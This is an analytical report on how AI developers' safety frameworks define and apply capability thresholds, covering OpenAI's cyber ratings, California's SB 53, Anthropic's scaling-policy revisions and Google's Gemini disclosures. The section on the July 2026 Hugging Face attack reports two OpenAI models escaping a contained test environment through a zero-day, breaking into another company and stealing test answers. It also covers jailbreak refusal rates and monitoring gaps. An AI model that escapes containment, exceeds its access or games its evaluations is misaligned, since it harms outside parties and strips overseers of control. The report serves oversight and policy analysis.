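OpenAI had studied past cyberattacks that did severe harm and concluded that each took three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating a whole attack, and working consistently enough to cause wide damage or avoid discovery. It chose a test for each skill, and GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three:

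- In capture-the-flag challenges, a model breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. GPT-5.3-Codex matched its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, on the professional-level set.
- CVE-Bench, which OpenAI used to measure consistency, consists of real flaws in web applications. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90 percent and GPT-5.2-Codex 87 percent.
- OpenAI's Cyber Range simulates attacks on whole networks. GPT-5.3-Codex solved 12 of 15 scenarios and GPT-5.2-Codex solved 8.

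The Cyber Range counts a scenario as solved if the model succeeds at least once in 16 attempts, which is a generous rule. A model with a 10 percent chance of success on each attempt would solve a scenario under this rule about four times out of five.

OpenAI had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High because it wasn't consistent enough, but the margin was small. On CVE-Bench, OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the gap between 87 and 90 percent is about three successful attempts out of 102. If that benchmark decided the classification, about three attempts determined whether a model got the extra safeguards.

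OpenAI considered passing all three tests necessary for High but not sufficient. It noted that the Cyber Range didn't yet include a hardened target, with defenses and monitoring that could disrupt an attack in progress. The model failed three scenarios, one of which required it to evade software that detects intruders. Irregular, a security company that also tested the model, found that it succeeded in 86 percent of attempts at simulated network attacks but only 53 percent of attempts at evasion, and that it solved none of Irregular's more realistic multi-stage scenarios. Because one way of meeting the definition of High requires "reasonably hardened" targets, OpenAI had grounds to place the model below High, but it treated the model as High as a precaution.

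### "In conjunction with"

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards that High requires (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, Fortune). OpenAI answered that these safeguards are needed only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently for extended periods, which it believed the model lacked. It also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said that it had tried to clarify the intent in the system card.

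The phrase comes from the framework's table of thresholds, which lists risks in one column and safeguards in another. In the risk column for High, OpenAI warns that models able to bypass its sandboxes (sealed-off test environments) or monitoring could undermine its control of every other risk. That warning begins "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". In the safeguards column, OpenAI requires protection against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment and doesn't mention autonomy.

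The Midas Project reads the safeguards column as requiring every listed safeguard for a High model. OpenAI reads each safeguard as addressing a particular risk, so a safeguard against a risk that requires autonomy is needed only for models with that autonomy. The column's heading, "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", gives OpenAI's reading some support. That reading also makes practical sense, because a model that loses track of its task after an hour is unlikely to escape and evade its developer for a week.

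But an appendix to the framework covers non-autonomous models. It lists claims that OpenAI could use to show that its misalignment safeguards are good enough, and one is "Lack of Autonomous Capability", with tests of long-range autonomy as the evidence. Under the appendix, a lack of autonomy is a way to satisfy the requirement, and OpenAI would have to make the case in a safeguards report that its Safety Advisory Group reviews. On OpenAI's reading, it never needs to make that case. Another table calls for a "misalignment" safeguards report if a model is High in any category, but lists this as a "potential response" under long-range autonomy, so it's unclear whether the report is due before anyone has found autonomy.

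The Midas Project's reading fits the text better. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post from April 2025, also tied the safeguards to the cyber level, describing cyber as the only category that "triggers safeguards against misalignment". The post predates the dispute, so it wasn't taking a side, but it wasn't addressing the question of autonomy.

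Another possible defense for OpenAI was that the requirement covers "large-scale internal deployment", whereas the complaint was about a public release. The framework also doesn't define "large-scale", which could refer to the number of employees using a model, the number of copies running or the amount of work they do. A deployment could be small by one measure and large by another, as when ten researchers run 10,000 copies.

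### How OpenAI tested for autonomy

Even on OpenAI's reading, it needed to know whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. The framework defines this as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a long sequence of actions sufficient for a High-level threat such as a cyberattack. The model must also be able to deceive people when the attack requires it.

OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to assess long-range autonomy and was working on better tests. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model "did not demonstrate" this ability in "proxy evaluations", and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the finding. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led public benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

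OpenAI therefore handled uncertainty about the two abilities in opposite ways. It treated the model as High in cyber because it couldn't rule that level out, but treated it as lacking autonomy because the tests hadn't demonstrated any. Applying the cyber rule to autonomy would have required evidence strong enough to rule it out, which imperfect proxy tests could hardly provide.

The two abilities also overlap. One way to reach High is to automate whole cyber operations, and OpenAI said it couldn't rule this out for GPT-5.3-Codex. A model that can carry out a whole attack on its own nearly meets the definition of long-range autonomy, unless the attack also requires deceiving people. OpenAI could have avoided this problem by relying only on the other way to reach High, finding and exploiting flaws, which a model might do in short bursts. Instead, the system card mentions both and describes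 the model as having "improved long-horizon autonomy".

### From wording to law

Since January 2026, SB 53 has required large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, which was previously voluntary. Nolan reported that penalties could reach millions of dollars. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the possible violation "especially embarrassing" because the law lets a company choose its own plan and change it when necessary. OpenAI could, for example, have added the words "if the model has long-range autonomy" to the safeguards column before the release.

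The ambiguity would help OpenAI more if California accused it of making a false statement about its compliance than if California accused it of failing to follow its framework. OpenAI could answer the first charge by invoking the law's good-faith exception. For the second, a court would have to decide what the framework means. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, but a safety framework isn't a contract, so it's uncertain whether a court would apply the same principle.

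California's Attorney General wouldn't confirm or deny an investigation. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026) returned to the complaint in July but mentioned no action by the state.

In May, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI said that the Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond legal requirements, and that the new document applies its relevant parts to specific legal duties. In a similar case today, a critic would first have to show that the disputed sentence is among the parts applied to those duties. Nolan's two articles reflect the uncertainty. The February article described OpenAI's safety commitments as legally binding in California, while the July article called the Preparedness Framework voluntary.

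The two regimes also set different thresholds for harm. Severe harm under the Preparedness Framework begins at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while a catastrophe under California's statute begins at more than 50 casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. A model that could help someone do $20 billion in damage would pose a catastrophic risk under the statute but not necessarily a severe one under OpenAI's policy.

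### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, had escaped a locked-down test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation. They used a zero-day vulnerability to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to steal the test answers. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* adds that the models were running with reduced safeguards so that OpenAI could measure their full abilities, and that nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face.

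OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High. Calvin said it looked "awfully like" the unreleased model had met the Critical criteria, and Johnston thought a plain reading of the definition would rate the models as Critical. If they were right, the framework required OpenAI to halt further development. The table compares the two ways a model can meet the Critical definition with the public facts.

| Element | Public facts | Met? |
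|---|---|---|
| *Exploit route* | | |
| Working zero-day exploits | The models used at least one | Yes |
| "Of all severity levels" | The severity of the flaws is unclear | Unclear |
| "Many" hardened critical systems | Parts of two companies' systems | Probably not |
| No human intervention | The models worked independently over a weekend | Yes |
| *Strategy route* | | |
| Devising and executing a whole attack | The models escaped, broke in and took the answers | Yes |
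| A novel strategy | The attack used a previously unknown flaw | Probably |
| Hardened targets | One was an environment built to contain the models | Disputable |
| Only a high-level goal | The models chose Hugging Face themselves | Yes |

The exploit route is hard to establish from a single incident. Johnston pointed out that "of all severity levels" might require a deeper flaw, such as one that gives an attacker control of the core of an operating system. OpenAI presumably meant that the model's abilities must extend to the most severe flaws, although read literally, the phrase would exclude a model that finds only those and misses minor ones. OpenAI doesn't define "many" with a number, but two organizations are probably too few.

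The attack comes much closer to meeting the strategy criterion. OpenAI gives "involving novel zero-days" as an example of what makes an operation novel, and the attack seems to fit. The framework also lists OpenAI's own infrastructure, along with military and industrial systems, among the targets that make Critical models dangerous.

The remaining term is "hardened". The stronger the original barriers around OpenAI's test environment were, the stronger the case for Critical. OpenAI could argue that the environment wasn't hardened enough to count, but it would then have to admit that it had tested dangerous models behind weak barriers. Its later repairs lend some support to this argument. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had removed potentially vulnerable shared services and reduced standing access privileges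 in its research systems.

It is also unclear how often a model must succeed. The definition concerns what a model "can" do, and ordinarily one success proves that it can. But a threshold meant to predict future harm might require regular success. The attack also involved two models, while the definition refers to one, so it matters which model found the flaw and which carried out the break-in.

OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's specific questions about the Critical level. It called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report after a review with outside advisers. On August 7, OpenAI stated that it had assessed its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High and not Critical, but it didn't address each element of the definition. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, had argued that if the attack didn't meet the Critical threshold, OpenAI needed to explain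 much more about how the threshold works. That seems fair, because outsiders can't tell where the threshold is if OpenAI gives only its conclusion.

The attack also weakened OpenAI's defense in the February dispute. Johnston asked where the misalignment safeguards were now that a High model had clearly acted autonomously for a long time. According to Constantin, OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do. The company had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and the largest training runs rather than evaluations. The framework's phrase "large-scale internal deployment" leaves a similar gap, since it would hardly cover a few copies of a model being evaluated.

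### "Halt further development"

The next model forced OpenAI to apply the Critical level itself. Between August and November 2026 it took these steps:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| August 7 | Announces that it can't rule out Critical for Astra, and pauses activities involving Astra that don't meet stricter security rules |
| August 18 | Reports a two-week pause in some training, keeps its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, and promises to "evolve" the framework |
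| August 28 | Restarts the large run |
| September 1 | Rates Astra Critical and judges its safeguards sufficient for release |
| September 3 | Releases the model as GPT-6 Astra |
| September 28 | States that it is working on a framework for the safety documents it wants before training runs |
| November 18 | Publishes an account of its safeguards from training to release |

The definition of Critical hardly changed in the first weeks of this process. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* repeats the 2025 wording almost exactly, omitting only the condition that the model be "tool-augmented". The omission makes little difference, since the same post describes what Astra can do "with the right tools and access".

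OpenAI's plain-language summary differs more. It describes a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". A model that needs a person to step in twice during a long attack could fit this summary but not the definition, because the person intervenes without guiding each step. The summary also omits the requirements that the systems be critical and the exploits cover all severity levels.

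OpenAI's response is harder to reconcile with the 2025 text, which called for a halt. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on August 7 that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required. OpenAI confirmed on August 18 that some of Astra's training and evaluation was continuing under the new rules, while many other activities remained paused. The two-week training pause was a response to both the Hugging Face attack and concern about Astra.

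OpenAI can still argue that it complied. The framework requires the halt only until the company has "specified" safeguards and security standards that would meet a Critical standard, which literally means until it has written them down. A separate rule then requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development. OpenAI had defined stronger security requirements by August 18 but was still implementing them.

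The timing of OpenAI's decision supports this argument. In August, OpenAI couldn't rule out Critical but hadn't decided that Astra had reached it. The framework requires additional safeguards for models that a developer forecasts will reach Critical, but it doesn't explicitly require a halt. By the time OpenAI decided that Astra was Critical, on September 1, it also had safeguards that it considered sufficient. On this account, OpenAI never had a Critical model without a standard for it. But OpenAI had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High as soon as it couldn't rule out High. Under the same rule, Astra would have counted as Critical on August 7, and any further development would have depended on whether the standards were already specified.

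A complete halt could also have been counterproductive, because OpenAI needed to run Astra to test its abilities and safeguards. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new secure environments first. The 2025 text has no exception for such work. An exception for safety tests, with a list of what qualifies, would have made the rule easier to follow and to check.

In the framework, OpenAI also said it expected to update the document before any model reached Critical. Astra reached that level while OpenAI was still using the 2025 definition. On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described the rules for training runs as guidelines that the company was still codifying. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* organized the company's safeguards by stage, with containment during research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use, and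 protection against misuse and misalignment after release. This structure is better suited to risks like the Hugging Face attack, which happened during testing, than a framework built mainly around release decisions.

Some of the new rules are far more exact than the capability levels. Under the monitoring system that OpenAI described in August, a likely breach of a critical security boundary alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Unlike the definitions of High and Critical, this rule specifies what happens in case of doubt. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring adds about 20 percent to the compute used for the inference it covers.

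### The evidence for Astra's rating

OpenAI based the Critical rating on several kinds of evidence. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working exploits. Because the model might have seen the answers during training, OpenAI built another version from 20 recent, severe flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra did much better on this version than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and exploited two previously unknown flaws (zero-days) during the test. In expert-led assessments, Astra also broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

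This is much better evidence for the exploit route than the Hugging Face attack. Full control of an operating system is the kind of severe result Johnston thought the definition might require, and outside experts can examine the two V8 flaws once V8's maintainers have fixed them. "Many" is still an extrapolation from a few systems, but a reasonable one, because browsers and operating systems are among the most heavily defended software in ordinary use.

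It is less clear whether Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, because the framework doesn't define an acceptable level of remaining risk. On OpenAI's test of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. A refusal rate alone can't establish that safeguards are sufficient, because an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, ten attempts would give a 59 percent chance of at least one success. This isn't an estimate of the actual risk, because real attempts aren't independent and OpenAI also uses classifiers and account monitoring.

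OpenAI also limited access to Astra's most advanced cyber functions. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged this would block some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to fix their own weaknesses. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied the release, called Astra its first model to reach Critical. OpenAI also rates GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version from November, as Critical. If the newer model can do what GPT-6 Astra could, it meets the definition for the same reasons.

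### The UK institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, provides outside evidence on both models. It describes a test on Zero Energy, the hardest simulated company network the institute has built. The institute designed its recent networks in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's cybersecurity authority. Zero Energy has stronger security than the institute's earlier networks, and its designers didn't plant a way in. Both Astra models compromised it without human help in every completed run. The institute concluded that cyber capability had advanced rapidly since April, when it reported the first model to complete its simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network.

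Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 attempts, the fastest of which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computation. This suggests, with 95 percent confidence, that its true success rate on this network is at least 78 percent. OpenAI's browser and operating system results show that Astra could find a way in. The institute's runs show that it can carry out a whole attack reliably, so they mostly support the strategy route, on which OpenAI had published less.

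The institute turned off the models' cyber safeguards for the test. This is the right way to test against a capability threshold, and the Preparedness Framework calls for testing versions of a model that rarely refuse. But the result doesn't show what an ordinary customer could do with the public version, or whether the safeguards are sufficient for release.

A setup error gave the models extra access at the start, so they had a little more to work with than the high-level goal in the definition. Nobody was defending the network. In February, OpenAI had described a hardened target as one with defenses and monitoring that could disrupt an attack, and had discounted its own Cyber Range because it lacked them. By that standard, Zero Energy is only partly hardened, despite its stronger controls. It's also a single simulated network, whereas the exploit route requires many real ones.

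While those questions remained open, the National Cyber Security Centre urged organizations to reassess their resilience now, as reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

The test is also relevant to the July dispute. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to compromise Zero Energy in every attempt, which supports OpenAI's decision to rate it below Critical, even though it took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The result doesn't settle the rating of the more capable, unreleased model that also took part.

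## What counts as a new model, a release or an attacker

A policy can describe dangerous abilities precisely but leave unclear when a company must test for them, when it must publish the results, and who it must keep away from the model. Disputes over these duties have depended on the meaning of ordinary words such as "experimental" and "insider".

### When to test again

Developers change their models constantly, and a full round of safety tests can take about a month, so they need a rule for when a model has changed enough to require new tests. The early policies based that rule on effective compute, which includes gains from better methods as well as extra computation. If a new method produces a model as good as the old method would have with three times the computation, effective compute has tripled.

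The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, called for tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even during a training run, and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. In December 2023, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* called for tests whenever effective compute had more than doubled, or after a "major algorithmic breakthrough". OpenAI did not define "effective compute" or "major algorithmic breakthrough".

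A company can apply either multiple only if it knows how much its methods have improved, so neither is as exact as it looks. In the March 2025 version of its policy, Anthropic roughly estimated that training compute for frontier models grew 4.2-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, that more efficient algorithms were worth a further 2.8-fold a year, and that improvements after pre-training were worth a further 3-fold. Multiplied together, these come to about 35-fold a year.

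Suppose a developer finishes a model five months after its last round of tests, having used 1.7 times as much computation as for the previous model. Over five months, a gain of 2.8-fold a year comes to 2.8^(5/12), or about 1.54, and a gain of 3-fold a year comes to about 1.58. Leaving aside any deadlines set by the calendar, the result depends on which gains the developer includes:

| What the developer counts | Increase since the last tests | Test due at 2×? | Test due at 4×? |
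|---|---|---|---|
| Computation only | 1.7 | No | No |
| Computation and better algorithms | 2.6 | Yes | No |
| Computation, better algorithms and post-training | 4.1 | Yes | Yes |

The post-training figure was Anthropic's informal estimate. If the true gain was 2.5-fold a year rather than 3-fold, the total in the last row would be 3.8, and the fourfold rule wouldn't require a test.

Anthropic's definition changed between the last two rows. In 2023 it counted improvements to both pre-training and fine-tuning. By March 2025 it measured effective compute from the pre-trained model and required a full assessment once six months' worth of later improvements had accumulated. Anthropic said it did not yet have a metric for those improvements. Under the 2025 version, the model in the example would be at 2.6 and could go another month without a full assessment.

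A developer can measure the model instead of assuming a yearly gain. Anthropic planned to do this, at first using the model's prediction errors on a set of test data and later using its performance on a weighted mix of subjects such as coding and science. But the choice of weights can also determine whether a test is due. Suppose a new model performs as well as the old one would have with 6 times the computation in coding and twice the computation in science. With equal weights, the geometric mean is 3.5 and no test is due. If coding counts twice as much as science, the mean is 4.2 and a test is due. Anthropic called the choice of method an open research question and reserved the right to replace the metric.

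### Three days late

In October 2024, Anthropic published a review of how well it had followed its policy in the first year. It had completed its most recent tests three days after the three-month interval ended. The company called its definition of the interval ambiguous. The 2023 policy required tests every three months but didn't specify whether to count from the start or the end of a round. Anthropic defended the delay by saying that its staff had used the time to get better performance out of the model, which made the tests more informative.

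The review also covered the replaced placeholder tasks. Some other tests didn't use basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability, such as having it reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. A low score on such a test may reflect poor prompting, though Anthropic thought the tests were unlikely to have seriously underestimated the model's ability.

The remaining lapse concerned the policy's safety buffer, and it matters more than the three days. Anthropic had aimed to design its tests to give a warning at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. Suppose the warning comes at 100 units and the danger begins at 600. A model at 99 units passes the test, and its next test is due by 396 units, which is four times as much compute but still below 600. This works only if the buffer is larger than the fourfold interval between tests. If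 the danger actually began at 300, a model could become dangerous before its next test.

In one domain, Anthropic hadn't explicitly designed its tests to establish that gap. It conceded that its techniques couldn't predict a buffer with confidence, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. It judged the risk minimal because abilities were improving smoothly at the time. That may well have been true, but the company had put a number in its policy before it had a way to measure the gap.

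Anthropic concluded that none of the lapses posed more than minimal risk, that its policy needed more flexibility, and that its staff needed a better way to track compliance. It deserves credit for publishing the review, since outsiders could hardly have found these lapses. The company could identify a three-day delay only because its policy set a definite interval.

### What replaced the multiples

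In the same month, Anthropic lengthened the interval from three months to six and replaced the sixfold buffer with informal forecasts of how much a model would improve before the next tests. It said the shorter interval had forced its teams to test often when they should have been improving the tests. Two good rounds a year are probably better than four hurried ones. But by Anthropic's growth figures, a model could improve almost 4-fold in pre-training and another 1.7-fold afterwards without reaching either limit. The combined improvement would be nearly 7-fold, which exceeds the old buffer.

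The current version of Anthropic's policy has no multiple. The company publishes a risk report every three to six months. Between reports, it publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model that it determines is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analyzed in public. Because the company compares the new model with those it has analyzed, not with its latest release, a series of small gains in capability should eventually add up to a significant one.

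OpenAI's 2025 framework ties its measurements to "each covered deployment". The company noted that advances in reasoning let it improve models with less training and release them more often, so it wanted automated tests that could keep up, with occasional deeper checks. As part of its separate framework for legal duties, OpenAI will reconsider its reports on its most capable models at least every six months under EU rules, and revise them if post-training changes what a model can do, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*.

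Replacing "four times the effective compute" with "significantly more capable" made the threshold vaguer, but by less than it seems, because the company had estimated the multiple itself, from data that outsiders didn't have, and could choose among several defensible methods.

### An "experimental" Gemini

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental was certainly a new model, but it was unclear whether Google had released it. Google made it available free to anyone on March 25, 2025, and published nothing about safety tests that day. The campaign group PauseAI describes it as arguably the most capable model any company had released by then. On April 3, Google's head of product for Gemini told the news site TechCrunch that there was no model card, a document describing a model and its safety tests, because the company considered the release "experimental".

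The missing card mattered because Google had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024, at an international summit in Seoul hosted by Britain and South Korea. Signatories promised to "publicly report" their models' capabilities and risk assessments, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust over delayed Gemini* (2025). They also promised to disclose whether outside organizations, such as government safety institutes, had taken part in testing. In April 2025, Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card in apparent violation* (2025) reported that critics saw a breach of the Seoul commitments and of earlier promises to the US government.

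According to TIME, Google published a model card 22 days after the release with only a brief section on safety tests, and more detail followed on April 28. Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro model card published* reported that the company called the suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate" and promised a fuller technical report once the final version was generally available. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the documentation "meager".

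On August 29, PauseAI published an open letter from 60 British parliamentarians. They accused Google of a "failure to honour" its Seoul commitment and of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public", Fortune reported. They objected to the delay, the lack of substantive detail about external evaluations, and Google's refusal to confirm whether bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute had tested the model. They asked for a specific timetable for future safety reports. Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments, including those from Seoul, and that the institute and other outside testers check its models, including Gemini 2.5.

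This reply settles whether outsiders tested the model, but not when. Google told TIME that it had shared the model with the institute only after the March release. A government test after release can still find problems, but it can't inform the decision to give the public access.

There is a reasonable case for treating experimental versions differently, since companies learn from early users and a detailed report on a version that will last six weeks may be out of date by the time people read it. Google released an updated version in early May. But an attacker can use an experimental model just as well as a final one, and Google's was open to anyone. If Google had limited access to a few hundred testers, the "experimental" label would have reflected a real difference in exposure.

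Google also changed the March version's label from "Preview" to "Experimental", according to a footnote in the model card for the May version, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*. If a duty to report begins with a preview but not with an experimental release, the company can decide when the duty begins by choosing the label.

The parliamentarians' complaint about timing is nonetheless harder to prove than their complaint about disclosure. The promise to report publicly set no deadline, so a report after 22 days arguably kept it. Declining to tell reporters whether governments took part in testing is harder to reconcile with the promise to disclose that information.

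### Use inside the company

A company's own staff often use a model for months before customers do, and the first safety policies differed on whether that counted as deployment. In 2023, Anthropic applied its deployment measures to both internal and external use. For models at its third safety level, it promised to log all internal use, keep the logs for at least 30 days and monitor them for abuse. OpenAI defined deployment as ways of releasing a technology "for external impact". It would deploy only models whose risk was medium or lower after safeguards, but it would continue developing models whose risk was high. Its staff could therefore presumably use a model too dangerous for customers, although OpenAI required tighter security for such a model.

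The table shows what the current rules require if a company's staff use a powerful model for six months before its release.

| Rule | What the company owes in those six months |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The usual duties, if the company couldn't supply its customers without the model; use purely for research may be exempt |
| California's SB 53 | Regular summaries to the state of the risks from internal use, if the developer is large; no public report on the model yet |
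| Anthropic's policy | A public analysis within 30 days of determining that the model's risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those already analyzed |
| OpenAI's 2025 framework | Security controls for any High model, and safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment" if it is High in cyber |

Anthropic's 30 days begin when the company makes its determination, so if it takes two months to decide, the analysis can appear three months after staff start using the model. The policy does require the regular risk reports to cover, at a minimum, any model that the company deploys internally for "large-scale, fully autonomous research". A model that runs thousands of experiments, with a person approving each one, might not meet that description.

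OpenAI's framework requires only security controls for a model that is High in AI self-improvement, even though the danger comes mainly from researchers using the model inside the company.

A rule that begins at release would apply too late for incidents that happen during internal use or testing. One of the two OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 was unreleased. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed incidents in which advanced models gained access to real organizations during evaluations.

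### The insider footnote

Safeguards against theft depend on who might attempt it. Anthropic's ASL-3 Security Standard was meant to protect a model's weights from most attackers, including criminal hackers, terrorists and corporate spies. It also listed "internal employees", but a footnote limited which employees counted.

Until May 2025, Anthropic promised in that footnote to mitigate "most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". On May 14, it narrowed the promise to "basic" insider risk and excluded all "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders". It first applied the standard days later, to Claude Opus 4.

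Anthropic defined a "sophisticated" insider by access, although the word ordinarily implies skill. A sophisticated insider has persistent access to systems that process model weights, or can request temporary access. A basic insider has neither persistent nor temporary access. Skill doesn't affect the classification, so an expert hacker without such access is a basic insider.

Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, of whom 200 can get into those systems. Under the March wording, its security had to deal with most of the risk from all 1,000. Under the May wording, it could leave out the 200 with the best opportunity to steal the model. The definitions also overlap, because someone who can request access but hasn't done so fits both the basic and the sophisticated definitions. If any employee may submit a request, the standard could be read literally as covering no employees, which Anthropic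 surely didn't intend.

Anthropic called the change a minor revision and explained it in the changelog. For known weapons, it worried about large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, which it thought more likely through a universal jailbreak (one that works on any question) than through theft. It argued that the few employees who might be able to steal a model didn't change the risk much. For automated AI research, it worried mainly about AI systems sabotaging work inside the company, which doesn't require theft.

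Critics saw Anthropic as relaxing a requirement just before the company had to meet it. Anthropic gave reasons for considering the protection unnecessary, but not for reaching that view that week. The most charitable explanation is that preparing to apply the standard made its staff examine the wording closely for the first time.

The argument about numbers is also weaker than it seems, because one thief could publish the weights for everyone. If each of 200 employees had a 1-in-10,000 chance of doing so in a given year, the chance that at least one would do it would be about 2 percent. A company can't recall weights once they are on the internet, though it can fix a jailbreak once it finds it. That difference matters even if, as Anthropic could argue, a serious jailbreak is far more likely than such a leak.

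Others have asked whether cloud companies' staff count as insiders. Anthropic's policy required it to document how its models would meet the standard in a partner's environment, but the footnote didn't mention a partner's staff. The standard excludes sophisticated insiders, so it wouldn't cover a data-center technician with access to the machines who counts as an insider, but it would apply in full if the technician counts as an outsider working for corporate spies. Where the policy was unintentionally ambiguous, Anthropic would follow the judgment of its chief executive or Responsible Scaling Officer and aim to clarify the text in the next update.

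Anthropic's current policy no longer contains this list of attackers. The company found it "overly rigid" to fix specific controls in advance for future models. For known weapons, it plans to maintain or improve its existing protections, and it recommends that all developers take precautions against "opportunistic theft" of model weights. An engineer who copies the weights because they are within reach is an opportunistic thief in the ordinary sense, but the 2025 footnote counted such an engineer as a sophisticated insider.

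## Proposals for definitions that outsiders can check

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its fixed list of attackers as part of a broader rewrite that loosened most of its policy. Anthropic's reasons for the rewrite are also the best case against stricter definitions.

### The case for loose wording

In 2023, Anthropic hoped that when a model crossed one of the company's thresholds, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act. It later found the thresholds "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". By 2026 its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that it was high. Anthropic calls this the "zone of ambiguity". Slower studies helped little, because more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished.

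The old policy also implied that Anthropic would one day have to protect its models against the most capable state hackers, whatever its competitors did. RAND describes that level of security as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

Holden Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023 and later led Anthropic's rewrite of its own. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he argues that a fixed rule makes it harder to do the wrong thing later only if the people who wrote it predicted the future well, and that otherwise it hinders doing the right thing. Staff who find a requirement unreasonable may also follow its wording but ignore its purpose. Karnofsky calls this "goodharting", after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good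 measure once people make it a target.

He adds that the old policy distorted Anthropic's judgment of its own models. If the company had found that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to pause, which he thinks would have done the public little good. He therefore felt an "enormous amount of pressure" to find that the model had not crossed it. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions as a result.

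That is a good argument for milder consequences but a weak one for vaguer thresholds, because a company under pressure to classify a model as below a threshold will find that easier if the threshold is vague. One of Karnofsky's own examples supports precision. Some of Anthropic's staff believed that its ASL-3 security standard covered sophisticated employees with authorized access to the weights, while others believed it didn't. He thinks the stricter goal was unrealistic in the time they had, and that the company would probably have met the looser one even without the limits on outgoing data, which were a large part of its security work.

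### Who judges a "strong argument"

For the most serious risks, the new policy recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that the danger is low. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic decides whether its own argument is strong, and that even people who trust Anthropic may not trust every competitor that copies the wording. He accepts that a government could abuse a veto over new models, but wants more concrete wording until there is a process people can trust.

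In a reply to Karnofsky, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding on the company. He considers the change a broken promise. He had also predicted that Anthropic would weaken its planned security against state hackers before having to provide it.

Karnofsky answers that outsiders can compare what companies publish, such as their risk reports, and press the weaker companies to improve. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* takes a middle position. It favors honesty about constraints over commitments that a company won't keep, but notes that the new reports still depend largely on self-reporting and raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse.

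Much of the case for flexibility concerns how to measure a danger and what to do about it. Tests go out of date within months, and nobody can yet list the right safeguards for much more capable models. The baseline, the rule for doubtful cases and the choice of judge don't go out of date so quickly, so a company could commit to those three and still replace an outdated test.

### Pass marks on named tests

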